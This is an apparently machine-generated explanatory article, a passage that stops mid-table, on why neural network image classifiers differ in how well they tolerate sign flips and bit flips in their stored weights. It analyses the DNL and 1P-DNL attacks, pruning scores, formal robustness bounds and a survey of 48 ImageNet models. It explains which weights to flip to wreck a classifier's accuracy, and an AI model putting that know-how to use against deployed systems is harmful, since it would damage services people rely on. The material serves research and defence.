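# Why neural network architectures differ in robustness to weight perturbation

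## How networks store weights and how damage is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dalmatian", through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that reduces errors on a large set of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. They are stored in a file of millions of numbers, which a computer loads into memory whenever it runs the network. Weight perturbation is any change to these stored numbers, and a network is robust to it if the network stays accurate after the change.

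In a network with 25 million weights, nearly all of the weights matter little individually. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, changed the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights in 48 image classifiers, and many of the classifiers lost little or no accuracy. But they also cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, by 99.8% by changing the signs of two well-chosen weights. The number of sign changes needed to cause severe damage, and which weights must be changed, vary greatly from network to network.

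### Weights, kernels and layers

Most image networks consist largely of convolutions. An image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, and each of these three grids of numbers is a channel. A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network lays the kernel over one patch of a channel, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the kernel along and does the same again. This kernel detects horizontal edges:

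| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 |

On a patch where every pixel equals 1, the positive and negative weights cancel and the output is 0. On a patch with a bright top row (1) and two dark rows below it (0), the output is 4. Changing the 2 to −2 makes the output −4 on the even patch and 0 on the edge, so the kernel misses the edge and responds strongly where there is none. Galil and colleagues show the same effect in a trained classifier, where changing one sign in an edge-detecting kernel drastically alters its output for a picture of a dalmatian, and every later step works from that output.

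A layer applies many such kernels. The kernels that together produce one output channel form a filter, though writers often call the whole filter a "kernel" too. In a standard convolution, a filter has one 3 × 3 kernel for each input channel, so a filter over 64 channels has 576 weights. The layer's output channels become the next layer's input, usually after a step that sets negative numbers to zero.

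A network's stem is its first convolutional layers, which come before the repeated blocks that make up most of the network. In ResNet-50, the stem is a single layer of 64 filters, each 7 × 7 over three colour channels. It has 9,408 of the network's roughly 25 million weights, and every later layer depends on its output.

The usual test for these networks is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard 2012 version has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images whose correct class gets the highest score. Random guessing would give about 0.1%.

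### One weight, bit by bit

Computers commonly store a weight in 32-bit floating point, or FP32. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold the exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold the fraction *m*. The value is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right).$$

Take the weight 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is 124 (since 124 − 127 = −3), and its fraction bits encode the 0.25. Changing a single bit can do any of the following:

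| Bit changed | Stored exponent | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 0.15625 |
| Sign bit | 124 | −0.15625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 124 | 0.21875 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 125 | 0.3125 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 120 | about 0.0098 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 252 | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |

A sign flip turns *w* into −*w*, which changes the weight by twice its size, so a tiny weight stays tiny. An exponent flip multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two that depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the weight, while flipping the highest multiplies any ordinary weight smaller than 1 by 2¹²⁸. The number of flipped bits is therefore a poor measure of damage unless one also knows which bits flipped. Shorter floating-point formats such as FP16 and bfloat16 also have a separate sign bit, so a sign flip has the same effect in them.

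To save memory, engineers often store each weight as an eight-bit integer, a whole number from −128 to 127, with a scale shared across a layer or channel. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.15625 is stored as 16, which represents 0.16. In the usual encoding, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 16 into −112 and the weight into −1.12. This reverses the weight's sign and makes its magnitude seven times larger. Changing only the sign, from 16 to −16, would require flipping three bits.

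So strictly speaking, only floating-point weights have a sign flip. An integer weight can't jump to 10³⁷, because flipping one bit moves it by at most 128 steps of the scale. Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight changes it by twice its magnitude, which is a reason to expect more harm from flipping large weights. That reason doesn't apply to the top bit of an integer, because flipping it moves every weight in a layer with a common scale by the same amount.

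Stored bits can change by accident, through faults in the hardware, or because an attacker changes them.

### The building blocks

ResNet is named after its residual block, which He and colleagues write as *y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*, where *x* is the block's input and *F* is two or three convolutional layers. Each block, unlike the stem, has a residual connection that carries *x* past these layers and usually has no weights of its own. Corrupting *F* leaves *x* intact, but the resulting error is added to *x* and passed into every later block.

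Inception networks use parallel branches. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) proposed a module that applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling step (which keeps the largest value in each patch) to the same input. The module then stacks their outputs as separate channels, whereas a residual block would add them together. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the intuition that filters of different sizes pick up details of different extents, and the designer can give each size its own share of the parameters. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced Inception-v3, the version most relevant here. Inception-v3 replaces large filters with chains of smaller ones, such as two 3 × 3 layers in place of one 5 × 5, and has fewer than 25 million parameters.

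Batch normalisation appears in both families. During training, it rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*). After training, the mean and variance are constants, so the operation reduces to one fixed multiplication and addition per channel. It therefore can't correct for damage. If a damaged weight changes a channel's average output, the network still subtracts the old average, and a large multiplier enlarges the resulting error.

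Networks built for phones save computation with depthwise convolutions. The design in *MobileNets* (2017) applies a single filter to each input channel, then mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution. According to *MobileNetV2* (2018), the two steps together need 8 to 9 times less computation than a standard 3 × 3 convolution. A 3 × 3 depthwise filter has 9 weights, while a standard 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576, so each depthwise weight makes up a much larger part of its filter.

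Vision transformers (ViTs), which largely do without convolutions, cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In each transformer block, an attention step gives each patch a weighted mixture of information from the other patches. The network computes the proportions of this mixture separately for each image. A small two-layer network then processes each patch on its own. A residual connection runs around each of these two steps.

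### Model zoos and checkpoints

Researchers usually download these networks from a model zoo, a public library of code and trained weights for many architectures. The two that matter here are torchvision and timm, both built for the PyTorch programming framework. Galil and colleagues took their 48 ImageNet classifiers from these two libraries.

A downloaded model is a checkpoint, which is one particular set of trained weights. The architecture determines how many weights there are and how they connect, but their values depend on the training, including its length, the distortions applied to the images and the penalty on large weights. Two ResNet-50 checkpoints therefore have the same layers but may have no weight values in common.

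A table row labelled "resnet50" identifies the architecture but not the training recipe. In the results of Galil and colleagues, the undamaged ResNet-50 scores 80.4%, ahead of the deeper ResNet-101 at 77.4% and ResNet-152 at 78.3%. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that residual networks gain accuracy with depth, so ResNet-50 probably scores highest here because its weights came from a newer and better training recipe. EfficientNet-B1 starts at 77.4% in the table for one attack and 80.4% in the table for another, which suggests that two different checkpoints share the name. Differences between these rows therefore can't be attributed to architecture alone.

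### Accuracy reduction

Galil and colleagues measure damage as the share of the original accuracy that a network loses. If Acc₀ is the accuracy before any change and Accₖ the accuracy after *k* flips, then

$$AR(k) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_0 - \mathrm{Acc}_k}{\mathrm{Acc}_0}, \qquad mAR_{10} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} AR(k).$$

They concentrate on ten flips or fewer because practical attacks on hardware often manage only a handful. Here is an invented classifier that starts at 80% accuracy:

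| Flips *k* | Accuracy (%) | AR(*k*) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 5 |
| 2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 |
| 4 | 64 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 |
| 6 | 32 | 60 |
| 7 | 20 | 75 |
| 8 | 16 | 80 |
| 9 | 12 | 85 |
| 10 | 8 | 90 |

The ten reductions add up to 500, so mAR10 is 50%. A second classifier that lost half its accuracy at the first flip and nothing afterwards would have the same mAR10. The average is useful for ranking 48 models, but one needs the separate AR values to tell a slow decline from a sudden drop.

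The maximum AR is slightly below 100%, because a classifier that starts at 80% accuracy and ends up guessing still gets 0.1% right, which is an AR of about 99.9%. ResNet-50's AR of 99.8% means about 0.16% accuracy remained, which is practically chance.

The table includes a recovery at the fourth flip because real curves can recover too. When Galil and colleagues flipped the largest weights of MobileNetV3-Large, AR fell from 81% after two flips to 47% after three. The third weight was in the same kernel as an earlier one, and flipping it partly undid the damage. Something similar happens with the edge detector above. After the 2 has become −2, changing the −2 in the bottom row to 2 returns the output on blank patches to 0, although the kernel still misses the edge.

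An AR value also depends on the method used to select the weights to perturb. A low mAR10 with one method may mean that the network has no fragile weights or that the method failed to find them.

### The question

Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), a method from Galil and colleagues, selects weights by magnitude score, which is the weight's absolute value. It flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per kernel in convolutional networks. In an appendix, Galil and colleagues compared the magnitude score with others from research on pruning, which means deleting weights that a network can spare. Some of these, called second-order scores, estimate how sharply the network's output or loss curves as each weight changes.

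Some models were more vulnerable when weights were selected by second-order scores than by magnitude, while others seemed more vulnerable to selection by magnitude. Galil and colleagues responded by adding the two kinds of score together to make a stronger variant, 1P-DNL, which needs one run of the network on a random input. They did not explain why the models differed or say which models were in each group. An earlier version of the work, *No Data, No Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025), reports the same observation, also without naming the models.

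It is unclear how far this pattern holds for ResNet and Inception, and why. ResNet-50 looks like a promising case because one flip selected by DNL removes under 7% of its accuracy, while one selected by 1P-DNL removes over 99%. However, this result comes from a single checkpoint with an unusually good training recipe for its family. 1P-DNL also combines magnitude with gradient information, so it does not cleanly test second-order selection.

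The restriction to ten layers also complicates the comparison. If we count convolutions along the main path, the first ten layers of ResNet-50 are a one-layer stem and three residual blocks of three layers each. In the outline Szegedy and colleagues published of their improved Inception design, six plain convolutions come before the first Inception module. The candidates therefore come mostly from residual blocks in ResNet-50 and mostly from the plain stem in the Inception network, so any difference in how the two networks react may have little to do with the Inception modules.

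## What magnitude and second-order scores predict

Magnitude scores and second-order scores both estimate how much the loss rises when a weight changes. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is −log *p* averaged over the training images, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The Taylor expansion, a standard approximation from calculus, shows which assumptions each score relies on.

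### The effect of one sign flip

Treat the loss *L* as a function of a single weight *w*, with every other weight fixed. Let *g* be the slope of the loss at the current value of *w*, and let *H* be its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. If *w* changes by δ, then

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac12 H\,\delta^2 .$$

A sign flip takes *w* to −*w*, so δ = −2*w* and

$$\Delta L \approx -2wg + 2w^2H .$$

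At the end of training *g* should be close to zero, because otherwise a small change to *w* would reduce the loss further. That leaves 2*w*²*H*. Compare two weights:

| Weight *w* | Curvature *H* | Predicted damage 2*w*²*H* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

The smaller weight does more than five times the damage. Damage scales with the square of the weight, so a weight one-sixth the size needs more than 36 times the curvature to do more damage than the larger one. Here it has 200 times the curvature.

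If *H* were the same for every weight, ranking by 2*w*²*H* would give the same order as ranking by |*w*|. The magnitude score is therefore a second-order score that also assumes equal curvature.

The formula depends on the type of bit flip. Flipping the top bit of an eight-bit integer weight with scale *s* always changes the weight by 128*s*, so the curvature term is ½(128*s*)²*H* and does not include the weight's size.

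### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed this way of scoring weights for pruning. Deleting a weight changes it by δ = −*w*. They assumed training had reached a minimum, so *g* = 0, and dropped all terms above second order. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, had about 6.5 million entries for their network of 2,600 weights, so they kept only its diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature, and ignored interactions between deleted weights. Each weight's "saliency" is then ½*w*²*H*.

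In this approximation, flipping a weight's sign at a minimum raises the loss exactly four times as much as deleting the weight, so the weights rank in the same order for both. Away from a minimum, the rankings can differ because a flip has twice the slope term of a deletion but four times the curvature term.

Le Cun and colleagues wanted to move beyond the approximation that "magnitude equals saliency". They tested their saliency score on a network that reads handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of this score raised the error significantly less than deleting them in order of magnitude. The predicted increase in error matched the real one for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, and then diverged from it. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the divergence to the interactions and higher-order terms that their score leaves out.

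But this experiment tested the bottom of the ranking, where the weights are nearly harmless. A search for the most damaging flips takes weights from the top, where the changes are largest and the approximation is worst, so the score may not be good at finding the most harmful weights.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives, including the interactions between weights. They reported that magnitude-based pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights, and warned that "small weights can be necessary for low error". Interactions also matter for sign flips, because flipping weights *i* and *j* together adds 4*wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ* to the sum of their separate effects, and this term can be negative.

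Galil and colleagues work this out for two flips in one kernel. If *y* is the kernel's output on an image patch, the average squared change in *y* is

$$4\left(w_i^2\,\Sigma_{ii} + w_j^2\,\Sigma_{jj} + 2w_iw_j\,\Sigma_{ij}\right),$$

where Σᵢⱼ measures how closely pixels *i* and *j* vary together. Nearby pixels tend to be alike, and an edge detector has large weights of opposite sign. Take weights of 2 and −2, with Σᵢᵢ = Σⱼⱼ = 1 and Σᵢⱼ = 0.9. One flip gives an average squared error of 16, and both flips together give 3.2. This is the cancellation that DNL avoids by flipping at most one weight per kernel.

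Curvature is unlikely to be equal across a whole network. Le Cun and colleagues showed that the curvature for a weight is the square of the signal it multiplies, times the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's total input. A weight that multiplies a strong signal therefore tends to have high curvature. When a network uses one weight in many places, as a convolution does, the contributions add up. On a standard 224 × 224 image, ResNet-50 applies each stem weight at 12,544 positions and each 3 × 3 weight in its last blocks at only 49. Each contribution may be smaller in the stem, so stem weights don't necessarily have higher curvature, but the totals are unlikely to be equal.

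Galil and colleagues defend the magnitude score by arguing that curvature is roughly constant within a layer, especially an early convolutional one. This would justify comparing weights within a layer, but DNL compares weights across ten layers, which requires the curvature to be similar in all of them.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

The magnitude score has a more basic problem, and showing it doesn't require measuring curvature. Most convolutional networks use a function called ReLU to set negative numbers to zero. The argument starts with one unit in such a network and any positive number *a*.

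1. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by *a* multiplies its output by *a*, so ReLU(*az*) = *a* ReLU(*z*).
2. Suppose the unit has incoming weights *u*, a bias *b* (a constant added to its input) and outgoing weights *v*, so that it contributes *v* ReLU(*u*·*x* + *b*) to the next layer. Multiply *u* and *b* by *a* and divide *v* by *a*. The contribution becomes (*v*/*a*) ReLU(*au*·*x* + *ab*), which equals the old one. The network computes exactly the same function as before.
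3. The incoming weights are now on a scale *a* times as large, so the slope of the loss with respect to each of them falls to *g*/*a* and the curvature falls to *H*/*a*². The products stay the same: (*au*)(*g*/*a*) = *ug* and (*au*)²(*H*/*a*²) = *u*²*H*. The same holds for the outgoing weights, with 1/*a* in place of *a*.
4. The magnitudes do change, from |*u*| to *a*|*u*| and from |*v*| to |*v*|/*a*.

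Here is a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, no bias and an input of 1, before and after rescaling with *a* = 10:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight *u* | 0.2 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight *v* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output after flipping *u* | 0 | 0 |
| Output after flipping *v* | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Flipping *v* changes the output twice as much as flipping *u* in both versions. The magnitude score ranks *v* first in the original but *u* first in the rescaled version. It therefore gets the rescaled version wrong, even though both versions compute the same function and respond to each flip in the same way. A large enough *a* could move the top of the magnitude ranking to almost any layer.

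Batch normalisation makes rescaling even easier. If it follows a filter, one can multiply the filter and its stored mean by *a* and divide the learned scale γ by *a*, without changing the next layer. This works for every convolutional filter in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. During training, batch normalisation also removes the scale of the filter's output, so the filter's scale has almost no effect on how well the network fits the training images. A filter's final scale depends mostly on the initial weights, the learning rate and weight decay, which is a penalty on the squares of the weights.

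Magnitude is still somewhat informative in practice, because training doesn't choose scales at random. In a plain ReLU unit, for example, weight decay favours the value of *a* at which the sum of the squared incoming weights equals the sum of the squared outgoing weights. But this means the magnitude ranking depends partly on the training recipe, so two checkpoints could compute nearly the same function and still have very different weights at the top of the ranking. A network that tolerates flips of its largest weights may do so because of how training scaled its filters rather than because of its architecture.

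Rescaling doesn't affect comparisons within a kernel, since it multiplies all the kernel's weights by the same number, but it can reverse any comparison between kernels. Because DNL flips at most one weight per kernel, its final ranking consists entirely of comparisons between kernels.

Galil and colleagues also offer a guarantee for the magnitude score. If the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction, then in the quadratic approximation flipping a set of weights raises the loss by at least 2μ times the sum of their squares. Flipping the largest weights maximises this guaranteed damage. However, rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weights without changing the loss, so at any minimum the loss is flat in some direction. μ therefore can't be above zero, and the guaranteed damage is zero whichever weights are flipped.

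### What the 1P-DNL score computes

1P-DNL ranks weights by

$$S(w) = |w| + \left|\,wg + \tfrac12 w^2g^2\,\right| .$$

In this formula *g* is the slope of *R*, the sum of all the network's outputs on one random input, not the slope of the loss. For an image classifier, Galil and colleagues feed in random noise and add up the class scores, called logits. They start from a second-order expansion of *R*, set the interactions between weights to zero, and replace the curvature *H* with *g*².

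The sum of the logits is an odd substitute for the loss because a classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all 1,000 logits raises *R* by 5,000 without changing any prediction. The prediction may well change if one logit rises by 5 and another falls by 5, but *R* stays the same.

Suppose the final layer computes the logit for class *c* as *v_c*·*z* + *b_c*, where *z* is the vector of features from the previous layer. Subtracting the average of the *v_c* from each *v_c* shifts every logit for a given image by the same amount, so the predictions and probabilities stay the same. The new *v_c* add up to zero, which makes *R* constant. Its slope with respect to every earlier weight is then zero, so the 1P-DNL score of each earlier weight is just |*w*|. For any classifier of this kind, there is therefore another with identical predictions for which 1P-DNL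 and DNL rank the earlier weights identically.

Cross-entropy training tends to push networks towards this centred form, because its gradients don't change the average of the *v_c* and weight decay shrinks that average. Training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class doesn't have this tendency. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore differ in how much 1P-DNL improves on DNL if they were trained with different losses. ResNet-50 can't have been fully centred, because a single flip does far more damage with 1P-DNL than with DNL.

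The score's curvature term, *g*², also doesn't measure the curvature of *R*. In a ReLU network with fixed normalisation, *R* is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, so its true curvature is zero except at the kinks, where some ReLU switches on or off. The score replaces this zero with *g*². The second derivatives between weights in different layers are generally not zero, because a signal that passes through both weights is multiplied by both, but the score sets them to zero. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as EfficientNet and vision transformers, do have some true diagonal curvature, but *g*² doesn't measure that either.

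The squared slope does have a respectable origin. If the loss were ½(*R* − *t*)² for some fixed target *t*, its curvature in a ReLU network would be exactly *g*². For cross-entropy on one image, the curvature works out as

$$H = \sum_c p_c J_c^2 - \Big(\sum_c p_c J_c\Big)^2 ,$$

where *p_c* is the probability of class *c* and *J_c* is the slope of its logit with respect to the weight. This is a variance. It is large when the weight moves the logits of plausible classes by different amounts, and zero when it moves them all equally. The slope of *R* is the plain sum of the *J_c*, which can be large when the variance is zero and zero when the variance is large.

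Ranking weights by ½*w*²*g*² gives the same order as ranking them by |*wg*|, which is a first-order score. Galil and colleagues compare both |*wg*| and an Optimal Brain Damage score defined with the curvature of *R*. In a ReLU network, the exact version of that second score would be zero for practically every weight, and the version with *g*² would duplicate the |*wg*| ranking. Their report that some models are more vulnerable to second-order scores than to magnitude is therefore weak evidence about the curvature of the loss in a ReLU network such as ResNet-50 or Inception-v3.

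There is a further mismatch in the formula. The expression *wg* + ½*w*²*H* is the expansion for δ = +*w*, which doubles the weight. A sign flip needs −2*wg* + 2*w*²*H*. The next table compares the two, with *g*² in place of *H*, against the true change in *R* when no ReLU switches:

| *wg* | 1P-DNL term | Sign-flip expansion with *g*² | True change in *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
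| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All columns show absolute values. The 1P-DNL term is zero for a weight with *wg* = −2, although flipping it changes *R* by 4. When |*wg*| is much smaller than 1, the mismatch hardly matters because both expansions are roughly proportional to |*wg*|. But the term is then small too, so the score is close to plain magnitude unless |*w*| is also small.

The size of *wg* depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose weight A has |*w*| = 0.8 and *wg* = 0.1, while weight B has |*w*| = 0.3 and *wg* = 0.4. Their scores are 0.905 and 0.78, so A ranks first. Doubling the final layer doubles every logit, and *wg* for both weights, without changing any predictions. The scores become 1.02 and 1.42, so B now ranks first.

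1P-DNL is still a strong attack in practice, and the choice of random input barely matters. Galil and colleagues repeated it with ten random seeds on five architectures, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and the accuracy reduction varied with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The attack probably finds weights in early layers that are large, strongly influence the output, or both. Its success is evidence that gradients contain useful information that magnitudes lack, but it is much weaker evidence about curvature.

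### A sign flip is a large step

Even with the true loss and curvature, a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and a sign flip changes a weight by twice its magnitude. Compared with deleting the weight, flipping its sign makes the omitted third-order term eight times larger and the fourth-order term sixteen times larger.

A single ReLU unit with input 1 and weight *w* shows one way the second-order expansion can fail. If *w* = 1, the unit outputs 1, with slope 1 and curvature 0. The expansion predicts that flipping the weight's sign will change the output by −2, but the output stops at zero, so the true change is −1. If *w* = −1, the unit is off, and both slope and curvature are zero. The expansion predicts no change, but the flip turns the unit on and raises its output to 1. Averaging over many images helps, since most units are on for some of them, but this isn't possible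 with a single noise image.

The loss itself causes larger errors. For example, a two-class network might have a margin, the logit of the correct class minus the other logit, equal to a single weight *w* = 10. The cross-entropy is log(1 + *e*⁻ʷ), or about 0.00005. Its slope is about −0.00005 and its curvature about 0.00005, because the loss is almost flat when the network is this confident. The expansion predicts that a sign flip will raise the loss by 0.01. The margin actually becomes −10 and the loss rises by 10, a thousand times more than predicted.

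Accuracy can also improve while the loss gets worse. Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer of a digit-recognition network after their charts suggested that it was expendable. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. Even a perfect prediction of the loss would therefore not perfectly predict AR, the share of accuracy lost.

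If the quadratic approximation were accurate and *H* were measured exactly at a minimum, ranking by *w*²*H* would find the single flip that raises the loss most in any network, and ranking by magnitude could at best tie with it. The theory therefore predicts that second-order selection damages a network more than magnitude selection does whenever curvature varies. The results that need explaining are from networks that magnitude selection damages more. The cause in those networks is a poor estimate of *H*, flips too large for the approximation, interactions between flips, or the gap between loss and accuracy.

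### Formal bounds

A formal bound avoids approximation by considering the worst case. It gives a size below which no weight change can alter a prediction. Most such bounds start from the margin, here the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The prediction stays correct as long as the margin stays positive.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, follow an error forward from the damaged layer. At each later layer, the error grows at most by a factor equal to the largest sum of absolute weights going into any unit. Their theorem lets every weight in a layer change by up to ε. The same steps for a single sign flip, of a weight *w* that multiplies a signal *z*, give

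$$|\Delta\text{margin}| \;\le\; 2|w|\,|z| \times (\text{product of the later layers' factors}) \times \lVert v_i - v_j\rVert_1 ,$$

where *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the final-layer weights of the two classes and the last term sums the absolute differences between them. The bound contains the right ingredients, namely the size of the weight, the strength of the signal and the amplification further on. But it assumes that errors never cancel. With *w* = 0.5, *z* = 2, three later layers with a factor of 5 each and a final term of 4, the flip could change the margin by up to 1,000. For a network with a typical margin of 5 or 10, this rules out nothing.

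Weng, Zhao and colleagues had already tightened this kind of calculation. In Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, they enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, carry the resulting upper and lower limits through to the logits, and search for the largest ε at which the correct class is sure to win. They compared this certified ε with the changes made by a real attack, which alters weights so that a few chosen images go wrong while most others stay right. These are their results for the last four layers of a ten-layer fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

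| Layer | Certified safe change | Largest change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that shallower layers are more vulnerable. From layer 10 to layer 7, the change needed for the attack does shrink, but only by a factor of 1.7, while the certified value falls by a factor of about 4,000. Most of the fall in the certified value must come from the bound loosening as it passes through more layers, as they also point out. Since a sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, the certificate for layer 7 covers only flips of weights smaller than one millionth.

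The most general recent bound is in Evans and Tanner (2026), *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. It applies to any architecture and to changes in any number of layers. If γ is the margin and *L*_θ is the fastest rate at which the logits can change as the weights change, then a change Δθ can only alter the prediction if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\, L_\theta\, \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2 .$$

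Evans and Tanner's example is a ResNet-18 that they had deliberately trained to misbehave when pruned. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and *L*_θ was about 564, which makes the safe distance 0.0032. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by 2|*w*|, so the bound covers a flip only if |*w*| is below 0.0016. When they pruned the network, the prediction held at a change of length 0.073, more than twenty times the safe distance, and failed at 0.091. They estimated *L*_θ from derivatives at the current weights, so the guarantee depends on *L*_θ not rising nearby.

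Evans and Tanner also derive the exact smallest change that works within a single layer, assuming the later layers can be inverted near the current point. For one input, the size of this change is the distance the layer's output has to move divided by the length of the layer's input. In a five-layer network on a toy problem, the smallest sufficient change was 0.42 in the first layer and about 0.10 in the last two. The first layer was therefore the hardest to damage by this measure, the opposite of the pattern that Weng and colleagues found and that DNL relies on.

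Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small change. Evans and Tanner allow a coordinated change to all the weights in a layer and measure its total length, while a sign flip changes one weight by an amount the attacker can't choose. Galil and colleagues suggest that early flips do more harm because all the later layers can amplify them, and they cite a product of worst-case factors like the one above. That product limits how much harm an early flip could do, but it doesn't show that early flips do more harm than later ones.

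Multiplying worst-case bounds across layers is just as unhelpful for comparing architectures. If the layers inside a residual block amplify an error by at most *K*, the whole block amplifies it by at most 1 + *K*, because the residual connection also passes on the original error. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so with *K* = 1 the bound allows an error to grow 65,536-fold. An otherwise identical chain without residual connections has a bound of 1. This difference doesn't mean that residual connections make a network 65,536 times more fragile, because the bound assumes that all errors line up in the worst possible way.

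The theory can show that training matters. Tsai and colleagues trained small four-layer MNIST networks with their bound and a penalty on weight size added to the loss. They attacked every layer at once with gradient-guided weight changes of increasing size. Over the range of attack sizes, the best of the networks trained this way had about twice the area under the accuracy curve of the ordinary one. They report similar results for a convolutional network on small colour images. The architecture was the same in each comparison, so the whole difference came from the trained weights.

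For very small networks one can replace bounds with exact answers. The method of Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, checks every possible flip in a network with integer weights. It first treats a parameter as a range that covers all the values a flip could give it, and calculates whether any of them could change the prediction. If this rough check is inconclusive, it turns the problem into a set of equations and inequalities that a standard solver can settle exactly. Zhang and colleagues ran both steps on fully connected MNIST networks with eight-bit weights, using 20 images per network and allowing a single flipped bit:

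| Hidden layers × units per layer | Images with no damaging flip | Images with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 0 | 20 |

With three hidden layers, wider networks are safer. With five, the network with 30 units per layer is safe on all of these images, while the one with 50 has a damaging flip for every image. In both five-layer networks, the first check alone cleared about 99.9% of the parameters, so the outcome depends on the remaining 0.1% or so. Neither depth nor width predicts whether those parameters contain a damaging bit. Zhang and colleagues trained only one eight-bit network of each shape, so a second training run of the 5 × 50 design might have given a different result.

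## The survey of 48 pretrained ImageNet models

Galil and colleagues ran DNL and 1P-DNL on 48 ImageNet classifiers and published the results for each model. These results can be used to check whether ResNet and Inception networks tolerate flips of their largest weights but fail when gradients help choose the weights. ResNet-50 fits this pattern very well, and Inception-v3 fits it partly. GoogLeNet, the original Inception network, does the opposite. On the other four ResNets, the two methods flip almost the same weights, so the survey can't show whether those networks fit the pattern.

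### How the survey worked

The 48 classifiers fall into 13 families. AlexNet and VGG are plain stacks of layers, while ResNet, RegNetY and ConvNeXt use residual blocks. SqueezeNet, MobileNet, MnasNet, ShuffleNetV2, EfficientNet and EfficientNetV2 are designed to use fewer weights or less computation. The remaining families are Inception and the vision transformers. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, which lists the accuracy and size of each torchvision checkpoint, SqueezeNet has 1.2 million weights and ConvNeXt-Large has 198 million.

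Galil and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy after one to ten sign flips with each method, and reported the 960 results in two tables. The tables are the same in the current preprint and the journal version. Both methods follow the same layer and kernel rules, so on a given checkpoint they differ only in how they score the weights.

The tables have no error bars. Repeated runs of DNL don't require them, because it selects the same weights every time on a given checkpoint, but 1P-DNL depends on a random input, so a second run could give different numbers. Each table includes only one checkpoint per architecture, so the tables don't show how much either method's results would change if the same architecture were trained again.

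### Vulnerability by family

This table shows the average mAR10 (the mean accuracy reduction over one to ten flips) for each family and the range from its least to its most damaged member.

| Family | Models | DNL mean | DNL range | 1P-DNL mean | 1P-DNL range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2 | 98.9 | 98.7–99.0 | 96.5 | 93.4–99.5 |
| MnasNet | 2 | 97.2 | 94.8–99.6 | 93.2 | 86.6–99.8 |
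| Vision transformer | 5 | 92.7 | 75.2–99.7 | 88.7 | 75.2–99.7 |
| MobileNet | 3 | 90.9 | 88.4–92.1 | 97.0 | 91.2–99.9 |
| VGG | 4 | 77.3 | 67.4–91.6 | 77.3 | 67.4–91.6 |
| Inception | 2 | 72.5 | 52.1–93.0 | 74.2 | 71.3–77.1 |
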